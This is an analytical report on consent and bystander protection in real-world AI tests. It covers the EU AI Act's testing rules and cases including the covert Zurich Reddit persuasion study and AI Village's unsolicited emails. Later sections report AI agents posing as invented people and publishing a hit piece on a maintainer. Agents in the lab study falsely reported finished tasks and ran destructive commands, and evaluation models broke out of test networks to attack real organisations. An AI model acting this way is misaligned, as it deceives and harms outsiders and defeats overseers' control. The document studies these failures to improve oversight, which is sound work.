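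If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it. It must also reduce the danger immediately or, if it can't, suspend or end the test. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The victim doesn't have to be a subject of the test. The company is liable for any damage under existing EU and national law, but Article 60 doesn't require it to carry insurance.

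### What people must hear before they consent

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* requires the tester to give subjects clear and concise information about:

1. the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them
2. the conditions of the test, including how long their participation will last
3. their rights, including the right to refuse and the right to withdraw
4. how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded
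5. the test's identification number, and contact details for the company or its representative

Article 61's list of required disclosures includes inconvenience but not danger. The Act's definition of informed consent mostly fills this gap by requiring testers to disclose everything relevant to a person's decision, which includes any risk of injury. But a company that drafts its consent form from Article 61 alone could still omit the risks and what happens after an injury. US researchers, by contrast, must tell subjects about compensation for injury if a study poses more than minimal risk.

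Subjects have to consent before they take part, and the tester must date and document their consent and give them a copy. The New York researchers, who recorded verbal consent after people had encountered the robots, would not have met this standard. An American IRB can waive consent because the risk is low, but the Act does not allow this. *Recital 141*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that consent to a test is separate from consent to the use of personal data, so a job applicant might have to agree to both.

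### The exception for law enforcement

Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. Suppose the police want to test software that searches recorded footage from a railway station for the faces of wanted people. They can't ask every commuter, and a wanted man would hardly agree. (Live facial recognition by the police has separate and stricter limits.)

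Two safeguards replace consent. The test and its outcome must not have any negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete the subjects' personal data afterwards. Read literally, the first safeguard forbids any test that leads officers to question or arrest a commuter, even if the software has identified the right person. The police would therefore have to keep the results out of live investigations, for example by testing the software on cases they have already solved.

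These safeguards are hard to enforce, and the commuter depends almost entirely on the regulator, because he can't complain about a test he doesn't know about. He also can't withdraw, since subjects withdraw by revoking their consent and he never gave any. The police register the test in a restricted section of the database. According to the copy of Article 49 published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see that section, and its entries omit the summary of the testing plan.

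The exception covers work done by the police or on their behalf, so a contractor may be able to use it. It does not cover an asylum office that tests software on applications, although such tests are recorded in the same restricted section. The office has to ask for consent from applicants, who may well fear that refusing will hurt their case.

### Does a passer-by participate?

The EU AI Act defines a subject as "a natural person who participates in testing in real-world conditions" but doesn't define participation or give a test for it. By contrast, EU drone law defines who counts as uninvolved, and under the US research rules, whether someone is a subject depends partly on whether researchers obtain information about them.

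On a narrow reading, people participate only if they knowingly take part. This is the ordinary meaning of "participate", and it fits the procedure in Article 61. Testers must tell participants how long their participation will last and give them a copy of the consent form, which is hardly practical for someone who passes a robot for five seconds. Lawmakers also used the broader term "affected persons" elsewhere in the Act, but not here.

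The practical argument for the narrow reading is even stronger. Without a waiver for low-risk tests, a single pedestrian who refused or hurried past could make a street test unlawful. Yet Recital 141 says these rules are meant to speed up development, and in 2026 the lawmakers extended them to vehicles. Requiring signed forms from everyone on the pavement would make little sense if a car can be tested on a public road.

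The police exception is the main support for the wide reading, on which anyone exposed to the test participates. It uses the word "subjects" for people whom nobody has asked for consent, so a person can evidently participate without agreeing or even knowing. If only volunteers were subjects, the police would not need an exception. Recital 141 also justifies the safeguards by the possible consequences of testing for "individuals", and a robot can injure a pedestrian as easily as a volunteer. The narrow reading would also let a company avoid the consent rule by telling people nothing, because then nobody would knowingly take part.

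The reading that seems to fit the text best falls between these two. A person would be a subject if she agrees to take part, or if the system produces a prediction, recommendation or decision about her individually. This would explain both the police exception, since the software compares each commuter's face with a list, and the right to have decisions reversed. The word "prediction" would need a limit, because a robot's software also predicts where each pedestrian will walk. It could cover only outputs that somebody might use to judge a person, not those that only help a machine steer around her. The EU's Court of Justice has had little chance to settle this, as the articles have applied for only four months.

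### A test on a pavement

If the delivery firm from the pavement example moves its trial to a town in the EU, it must first determine whether its robot is high-risk. It probably is if it relies on a learning system to avoid people and that system needs an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation. In that case, a new provision, Article 60a, governs the test. If the software no longer learns once the robot is in use, the robot may not be high-risk. The AI Act would then not require anyone's consent, even though the robot is just as heavy.

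If the robot is high-risk and the country allows such tests, the resident who orders parcels and rates the service is a subject on any reading. The shop worker and the wheelchair user are also subjects on the wide reading, but not on the narrow one and probably not on the intermediate one. On the wide reading, the firm could get the shop worker's consent, because he is there every day, but it could not get everyone's, so it would have to close the pavement or give up the test.

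A wheelchair user who does not count as a subject of the test would have no right to refuse it, and nobody would have to tell her about it. The duty to protect people who are vulnerable because of a disability also covers only subjects, so it would protect a disabled customer but not her. She would still benefit from the rules on oversight, serious incidents and liability, which are not limited to subjects, but a robot that only delays her by blocking a kerb ramp would not have caused a serious incident.

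The authority could do a lot to protect bystanders through the testing plan. Under Article 60a, it must approve the plan, and national rules must ensure a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It could refuse a plan that makes no provision for people along the route, or insist on signs with a phone number. The Act permits these precautions but does not specifically require them.

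### A test in hiring

In the hiring test, the applicants must count as subjects, and the company needs their consent before the program ranks them. The ordinary meaning of "participates" fits the recruiter who uses the program better than it fits the applicants, but it would be absurd to require the recruiter's consent and ignore the people the program may reject.

Getting consent from job applicants is feasible because they already fill in a form. Making that consent voluntary is harder, because an applicant may suspect that refusing will count against her. The employer therefore has to offer an equally good alternative, such as having a recruiter read her application.

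Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and 80 agree to the test while 20 refuse. The program shortlists eight of the 80, and a recruiter shortlists two of the 20, so one in ten is shortlisted from each group. If the interviewers can see the program's scores, the two who refused may look weaker only because they have none. They are bystanders to the test, but they could lose the job because of it. Hiding the scores from the interviewers would prevent this, and the company could still compare the program's rankings with the interviewers' choices afterwards.

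### What the July 2026 regulation changed

Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The July regulation extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. It also added Article 60a for products under Section B, which include vehicles and aircraft. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B at the same time, so the delivery robot falls under Article 60a.

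Section B products mostly follow their own laws. Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products. A country that allows these tests must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission before using it. It is less clear whether the lack of a framework forbids the tests or leaves them to the country's traffic and product laws.

The frameworks must include most of Article 60, including consent, the time limit, withdrawal, incident reports and liability. They do not have to include registration or the reversal of decisions. Leaving out reversal is understandable, since nobody can undo a car's failure to brake, but there is no obvious reason to leave car tests out of the database. The drafting is also inconsistent, because Article 61 requires testers to give subjects a registration number, which a test under Article 60a may not have.

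Who counts as a participant matters even more on roads. Someone in Elaine Herzberg's position would not be a subject under the narrow reading, while the wide reading would have prevented Uber from testing on an open road.

The amended timetable puts the testing rules well ahead of most requirements for finished products:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
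| August 2, 2026 | Articles 60, 60a and 61 |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in Annex I products; equivalent rules for machinery due by this date |

Because of this order, a company can sell hiring software until December 2027 without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it seems to need approval and consent if it tests the same software first. The consent rule covers only tests before release, so the company can avoid it by declaring the software finished. This gives the company a reason to skip real-world testing before release, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

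The problem will shrink but not disappear once the other requirements apply. The consent rule will generally still not cover a firm that updates the software on robots already in service and then studies how they behave.

### The closed register

No registered test appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that there are none, because under the European Commission's *Article 71*, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see entries in the register of tests, unless the company agrees to publish them. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database explain how to register a system but do not mention tests.

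Companies have a legitimate reason to hide an unreleased product from competitors. But test subjects receive the test's identification number and contact details, so the secrecy mostly affects people who aren't subjects. A public entry with the place, the dates and a phone number would reveal little to a competitor and would let a wheelchair user find out whose robot was in her way.

### Software agents outside the rule

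Most general-purpose software agents fall outside these rules because they are not high-risk. The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it.

Whether an agent that browses websites, writes code and sends emails counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends. Acting without supervision is not enough to make it high-risk. Article 60 covers a real-world test before release if the maker offers the agent for screening job applicants, but probably not if the maker offers it as an office assistant, even if it emails hundreds of strangers during the test. The July regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise.

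The Act's transparency rules may require an agent to disclose that it is an AI, but they don't require it to disclose that it is being tested. The Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models don't require consent from the people an agent contacts.

Organisations can't be subjects on any reading, because a subject must be a natural person. If an agent under test breaks into a company's server, Article 60 gives the company no right to refuse or withdraw. Serious damage to the company's property would count as a serious incident, but Article 60 requires a report only if the article covers the test.

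## Experimental software agents that contacted strangers online

The EU's consent rule does not cover most software agents, and the US research rules do not cover most privately funded tests. People who test agents on the open internet have therefore usually decided for themselves whom to expose to them. One of the best-documented tests went badly even though it had gone before an ethics committee. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under false identities on an online debating forum, without telling anyone there.

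### The Reddit experiment

The forum r/changemyview, on the discussion site Reddit, has almost four million members. Somebody posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum appeals to researchers because its members ask to be persuaded and record when it happens. Its volunteer moderators ban undisclosed AI comments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous summary, describes the researchers' procedure. A program selected new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three methods. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. After a researcher reviewed the reply, a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

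For the personalised replies, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and therefore told it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

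| Method | What the models worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the poster's guessed attributes | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on past comments that earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that their AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human members. This large gap is hard to interpret. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest later disappeared from the forum. Awarding a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, also takes almost no effort, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later. Personalised replies, which were the most intrusive part of the experiment, did only about one percentage point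 better than generic ones, well within the margin of error.

Many replies also relied on invented experiences. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to sort 1,532 comments that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission, and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. Some claims were ordinary, such as working in tech. According to the moderators' announcement, archived as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users who awarded deltas to such comments may have been persuaded more by the false biography than by the argument.

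### What the ethics committee advised

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university says the committee gave only non-binding advice. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the application, from April 2024, covered four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, one of which involved AI agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI comments throughout the study.

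The researchers also changed the study without going back to the committee. According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones. By then it was unclear who was in charge of the researchers. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

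The researchers informed the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the last comments had been posted. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They filed a complaint requesting a public apology, a block on publication, and a rule requiring researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users. The university warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, arguing that the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal.

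The members learned of the experiment only on April 26, when the moderators announced it. Within days Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

### Could the study have been justified?

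The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The first claim is reasonable, since covert persuasion by AI is a danger and laboratory volunteers know they are being watched. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. But an offline test can't show how people respond to an AI they believe is a person.

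Swissinfo cites the misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that a study may have to hide its exact purpose but want participants to know from the start that they are in one. On those terms, the Zurich team could have recruited forum members for a study of online debate and told them only afterwards which replies came from a machine. The sample would have been smaller and the volunteers perhaps warier, but anyone who confided in a fake trauma counsellor would have already agreed to some kind of research.

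In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst allows for studies without prior consent on conditions much like those for a US waiver of consent. She adds that the knowledge gained must justify the study and that people must be able to withdraw their data afterwards. She thinks the Reddit study probably exceeded everyday risk when the AI posed as a trauma therapist, but admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen that it would do so.

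Ethics committees have to decide whether to approve a study of an AI agent before the agent has written anything, which is a serious problem for review. They can still set limits that don't depend on predicting each comment. The committee in this case could easily have banned invented personal histories as a condition of approval, and the researchers could still have tested how persuasive AI arguments are.

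The harm extended beyond the people who received replies. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. A real survivor of abuse who posts there may now meet more suspicion. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ethics rules built around individual consent can miss this kind of harm to a community, and suggest consulting the community first.

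### The Linux patches

A few years earlier, an American ethics board had misjudged an online community in a study that involved no AI. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, used false names to send flawed patches to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The patches looked like small repairs but would have introduced security weaknesses. The researchers were testing whether reviewers would notice, and said they warned the reviewers before any flawed patch could enter the code.

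The researchers did not consult the university's IRB until afterwards, and it decided that the study was not research on human subjects. The researchers said they were studying how a project accepts patches, but that process consisted of people reading emails and deciding whether to trust the sender.

In April 2021, after the same research group submitted more suspect patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred the whole university from contributing. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper. To restore trust, Linux developers then had to re-examine hundreds of the university's earlier patches, most of which turned out to be sound. This took much more of the maintainers' time than the experiment itself.

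### AI Village

In these two studies, people chose what to send or at least read it first, but AI Village removed that step. Sage, a US nonprofit, started the project in April 2025 to see how AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has a computer with internet access and an email account, and the agents coordinate in a group chat. Sage gives them a goal and lets them work almost entirely by themselves.

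In October 2025, the agents in Sage's project were working to reduce global poverty. They emailed more than 50 charities and received no replies, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), part of Sage's own record of the project. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so far fewer people probably received one.

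The agents' goal for the week of December 22 was to do random acts of kindness for a variety of people. Sage's kickoff message, printed in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), said that an act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. The agents began emailing thanks to software developers and teachers the same day, and they tracked their progress mainly by checking that each message had gone out. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business. These figures come from a language model's summary, which may contain mistakes.

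On December 25 an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, which can reveal an email address even when the owner's profile hides it. Pike published the message with a furious, obscene reply. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop" to the thank-you note he received.

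The email identified the model and the project, so recipients knew that a machine had written to them. It also included a notice that Sage published all conversations with the system by default. Pike could ignore the message, but if he had replied to complain, his reply might have appeared on the project's website.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). He thought Sage had missed the point by discussing the errors in the earlier emails. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he wrote, and the problem was letting them email real people "without any human review". He argued that a person should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame the model's maker, Anthropic,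 although the company had nothing to do with the experiment.

Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, replied that the agents needed accounts because Sage wanted to test how well they did real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event. In Gizmodo's *Legendary dev loses his mind over AI agent's unsolicited act of kindness*, he also defended the value of watching agents pursue open-ended goals. These are fair reasons for giving an agent an email account, but they don't explain why the agents had to write to people who had no connection with the store or the event. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little time, but conceded that Sage should have acted sooner, during the poverty goal.

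Sage then told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped, but some began preparing contributions to other people's software projects on GitHub instead. Half an hour after confirming the email rule, Binksmith had to forbid these contributions too. The email rule had not covered other ways of contacting strangers, and reviewing an unwanted code change takes a volunteer more time than deleting an email.

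### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to it. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code. Willison took that title from a blog post by Shambaugh, who described the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

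The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it, and he apologised. His anonymity makes this account hard to check. If it is true, it is hardly a defence, because it means he gave a program the ability to publish accusations without arranging for anybody to read them first.

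The operator had taken precautions that limited the risk to himself and made it harder for anyone else to notice that something was wrong. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak his personal data. He also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh points out in a later post, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the operator never explained why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

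The harm to Shambaugh went beyond the original post. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, some press coverage contained quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. He also lost much of his privacy by defending himself in public, while the operator kept his.

### How online tests differ from tests in the street

When a team tests robots in the street, every encounter takes staff time. In the New York plazas, three researchers had to be present whenever two robotic trash barrels met the public. A software agent can write to another stranger at almost no cost while its operator is asleep. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from an agent that said it had $4.75 in a digital wallet, limited funds for running its model, and 24 hours to turn the wallet's balance into $10 (Schneier,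 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The operator's three rules, as the agent listed them, dealt with identity and forgery and did not stop it from contacting strangers.

Such a test costs so little that one person can run it alone. The New York team needed an ethics board, a site manager and an insurer, any of whom could have questioned the plan. Rathbun's operator didn't need any of them, and US research rules would probably not have applied to him or to Sage.

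It is also harder to know whom to ask for permission online. Hurst compares forum moderators to a school's administration, which researchers have to ask before they start a study there. The comparison is good, although moderators can't consent for each member, just as a plaza's manager can't consent for each visitor. An email inbox has no moderator, and agents can post on websites without the owner's knowledge. In Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Much of this is unconfirmed, and for most of the sites nobody knows who was running the agents.

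Nobody was physically hurt in any of these cases, and the usual measures of risk fit them poorly. Lost time is the easiest harm to estimate. It is small for each recipient and grows with the number of messages, so a tester can limit it by capping that number. Deception and damage to someone's reputation don't depend on the number of messages in the same way. MJ Rathbun harmed Shambaugh with a single blog post, probably not much longer than a thank-you email. Protecting him would have required someone to review what the agent wrote, because a cap on messages would not have prevented the post.

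### Testing on people who agreed

Some tests avoid most contact with strangers by providing people for the agents to interact with. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment, sometimes helping them and sometimes attacking them. The agents had long-term memory, email accounts and the ability to run commands, much like those in AI Village, but they worked on an isolated server and talked to the researchers in a private chat group.

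This design still exposed serious faults. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Several reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One disabled its own email program to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Any of these faults might have harmed a stranger, whereas the researchers knew they were dealing with experimental agents and were looking for faults.

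The design reduced strangers' exposure but did not rule it out, because the email accounts might still have been used to reach them. A tester can prevent this by letting the accounts send mail only to listed participants. Isolation can also fail, as it did in several security tests in 2026, when agents that were supposed to be in a simulation reached real targets.

Experts can't show how a charity worker reacts to an unexpected email, or whether a forum member can recognise an AI, but many questions about agents don't depend on how the public responds. Without sending any emails outside the project, Sage could have learned that its agents invented addresses and mistook sent messages for kindness. At the suggestion of a member of the project's community, the agents also built a prototype website where people could sign up for help. They asked Binksmith to approve it on the last day of the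 goal but did not receive approval before the day ended.

### Human review before contact

Willison's remedy, that a person should approve each message to a stranger, would have been practical. At two minutes per email, a member of Sage's staff could have reviewed all 300 in ten hours over two weeks. Approval makes the tester, who has an interest in sending the messages, deal with the bad ones instead of the recipient. It also gives the tester a reason to send fewer messages.

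The Reddit experiment shows that review can still fail. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, condemned the study but acknowledged that people had read the comments before posting them. The workload was manageable, at 1,532 comments over four months, or roughly a dozen a day. The researchers still approved a comment written in the voice of a rape survivor, presumably because they were checking for insults and dangerous advice, and a false but sympathetic story contains neither.

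It would therefore help a reviewer to ask whether everything in the message is true, including what it implies about the sender, and whether the recipient would have a reason to want it, rather than whether the text looks harmful. The fake survivor fails the first test, and the email to Pike fails the second. If a message criticises a named person, as the post about Shambaugh did, the reviewer should not decide alone, because the agent's operator may share the grievance it expresses.

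Telling an agent to wait for approval is not enough by itself. Willison first thought that Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead of changing the instructions, then realised that an agent with a browser could register a new account elsewhere. So instructions are needed, but a tester can also block the agent's access to webmail and to any site where it could post. This would interfere with some tasks, but it would also have covered GitHub from the start.

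A tester can approve every message and still observe how an agent acts autonomously, by letting it work freely and holding its outgoing messages in a queue. The queue records whom the agent chose to contact, what it wrote and how many times it tried, which is most of what Sage wanted to know. Only the replies are missing, and if a tester needs those as well, the test is partly about the people who write them, so the messages should go to people who have agreed to receive them.

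## Security tests of AI models that reached outside organisations

To test whether an AI model can break into computers, a tester can build the network of an invented company, hide a piece of information in it and tell the model to find it. This exercise, known as capture the flag, involves no bystanders as long as the model can reach only the invented network. In 2026, models from at least four companies got beyond such networks and attacked real organisations.

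OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents were involved over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, have published detailed accounts of how their tests affected outsiders.

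### Whom Anthropic's tests affected

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, and in September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

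| Version of Claude | When | Wait before Anthropic sent notice | What the model did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | At least six months | Collected passwords, weakened a system's settings, read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | Probably April | About three months | Copied users' email addresses and chat histories, deleted an account |
| Internal research model | Probably June | One to two months | Downloaded files, installed a remote-control script |
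| Mythos 5 | July 18 | Nine days | Released harmful software that ran on 15 systems, entered a security company's database |

Two of these dates are inferences. Anthropic has said only that the earliest of the first three incidents dates from April. The research model's reasoning mentions June, which suggests that the April incident involved Opus 4.7.

The Opus 4.7 incident affected the most people. In four runs, the model mistook a real company for the invented target because their names were nearly the same. In July Anthropic wrote that the model had reached several hundred rows of the company's data. According to the more detailed September account, the model counted 433 users, downloaded all their email addresses and took chat histories. These people had signed up for a chat application and had no connection with Anthropic. Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties, but it is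 unclear whether that includes the users or only the company.

Luck limited the damage in the other cases. The research model broke off its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Mythos 5 published its harmful software in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new uploads for malware. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) used public logs to date the upload to July 18 and found that PyPI had quarantined the software within 18 minutes, though Anthropic says it was available for about an hour. PyPI's own security systems removed it days before Anthropic noticed the incident.

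In the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then searched for other machines and found one that belonged to a stranger. Unlike the test with the New York trash barrels, this one had no working stop command and nobody watching who could have ended it by hand.

### How long they waited to hear

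Anthropic acted fairly quickly once it began its review on Thursday, July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents on Friday and sent notices on Monday. By July 30 it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Those two organisations could not have protected themselves any earlier, because an organisation that doesn't know somebody has copied its passwords won't change them and can't warn its users. Most of the delay came from Anthropic not reading its records, which had contained the evidence the whole time. A search that took about a day found it.

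That first search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had agreed to look into the incidents but had not yet begun its review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they touched was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief and reckless in pursuing their task. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from that model's incident separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about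 1% of the time. Early notice is still better than late notice, but a tester has to correct it when the facts change, because an organisation may decide how seriously to take an intrusion based on the tester's first account.

### The student who argued with an agent

In the last week of July, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for software projects on GitHub that he could contribute to and add to his portfolio. He noticed hidden malware in a change somebody had proposed to a small networking program, and he posted a warning.

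Two users replied that Demir was wrong and explained why in detail. He told Reuters that their answers "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (republished in Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked his conclusion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and maintained his objection. The program's maintainer then refused the change. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI told him that both users were a single AI agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had been testing.

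AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. The runs weren't fully independent, because agents left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that the agent also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer.

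AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. That is fair if harm means an infected computer, but Demir and the maintainer had to spend time resisting an attack, and Demir doubted his own judgement for a while. This agent invented an engineer in Germany, whereas the thank-you emails from AI Village at least said that a machine had written them. The researchers behind the flawed Linux patches knew what they had sent, but nobody at AISI knew about the malicious change until a general security alert flagged unusual traffic on July 28, up to three days after the activity began.

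The institute acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. In effect, Demir and the maintainer were safety operators for a test nobody had told them about. AISI still says the incident happened in "a controlled evaluation", but only a volunteer's refusal kept the agent's code from reaching the program's users.

### Accidental and deliberate internet access

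Anthropic meant to keep its models off the internet and failed, whereas AISI deliberately connected its agents to it. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do.

The second arrangement amounts to a decision to expose outsiders. The tester gives an agent the task of attacking computers, removes the filters that would stop it, and connects it to the internet, which links nearly every organisation in the world. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they leave outsiders protected only by the agent's judgement of which targets are part of the exercise, and the test exists partly because nobody knows how the agent will behave.

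A tester can decide to expose people to risk without intending to harm them. Uber didn't intend its car to hit anyone, but it chose to test on a public road with the Volvo's automatic emergency braking turned off. AISI can say that it never intended or expected any contact with real people, but it allowed its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed.

A better defence of open internet access is that restricting it can also harm people. Real attackers have the internet, so an institute that tests models under artificial limits may underestimate what they can do and fail to warn the public before a dangerous one is released. AISI also notes that its settings were common practice. The argument would justify open access if nothing less could have supplied the tools, but a local copy of the usual download sites would probably have been enough for most of them. AISI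 reports that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to limit access and had the means to do so.

Testers also bear some blame when a model reaches an outside organisation by accident. Anthropic later conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and nobody had checked that layer properly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one partner's exercises produced all four incidents. Whether somebody left the connection open by mistake or by choice makes no difference to a company whose database a model has entered, but it matters for prevention. Preventing mistakes requires a technical check before every run, while a deliberate choice needs review by somebody who has the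 authority to refuse it and who has to weigh the interests of people outside the test.

### A risk judgement that expired

AISI had considered the risk of open internet access for earlier generations of models and judged it acceptable. It admits in its report that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Anyone who tests improving systems will face the same problem.

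The original judgement of the risk may well have been reasonable. A model that gives up after a few failed attempts, or can't open an email account, is unlikely to trouble a software maintainer even with full access to the internet. Its incompetence is an unlisted safeguard, which disappears when the tester connects a better model to the same setup. Because the network, the instructions and the staff stay the same, no visible change prompts anyone to look at the risk again.

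The rules for cars and drones don't help much here. The British advice on reassessing self-driving trials covers changes that somebody has to plan, such as removing the safety operator. A drone's weight affects how much harm it can do, and new software can't make it heavier. A software agent has no equivalent of weight, so an upgrade can make harm both more likely and greater.

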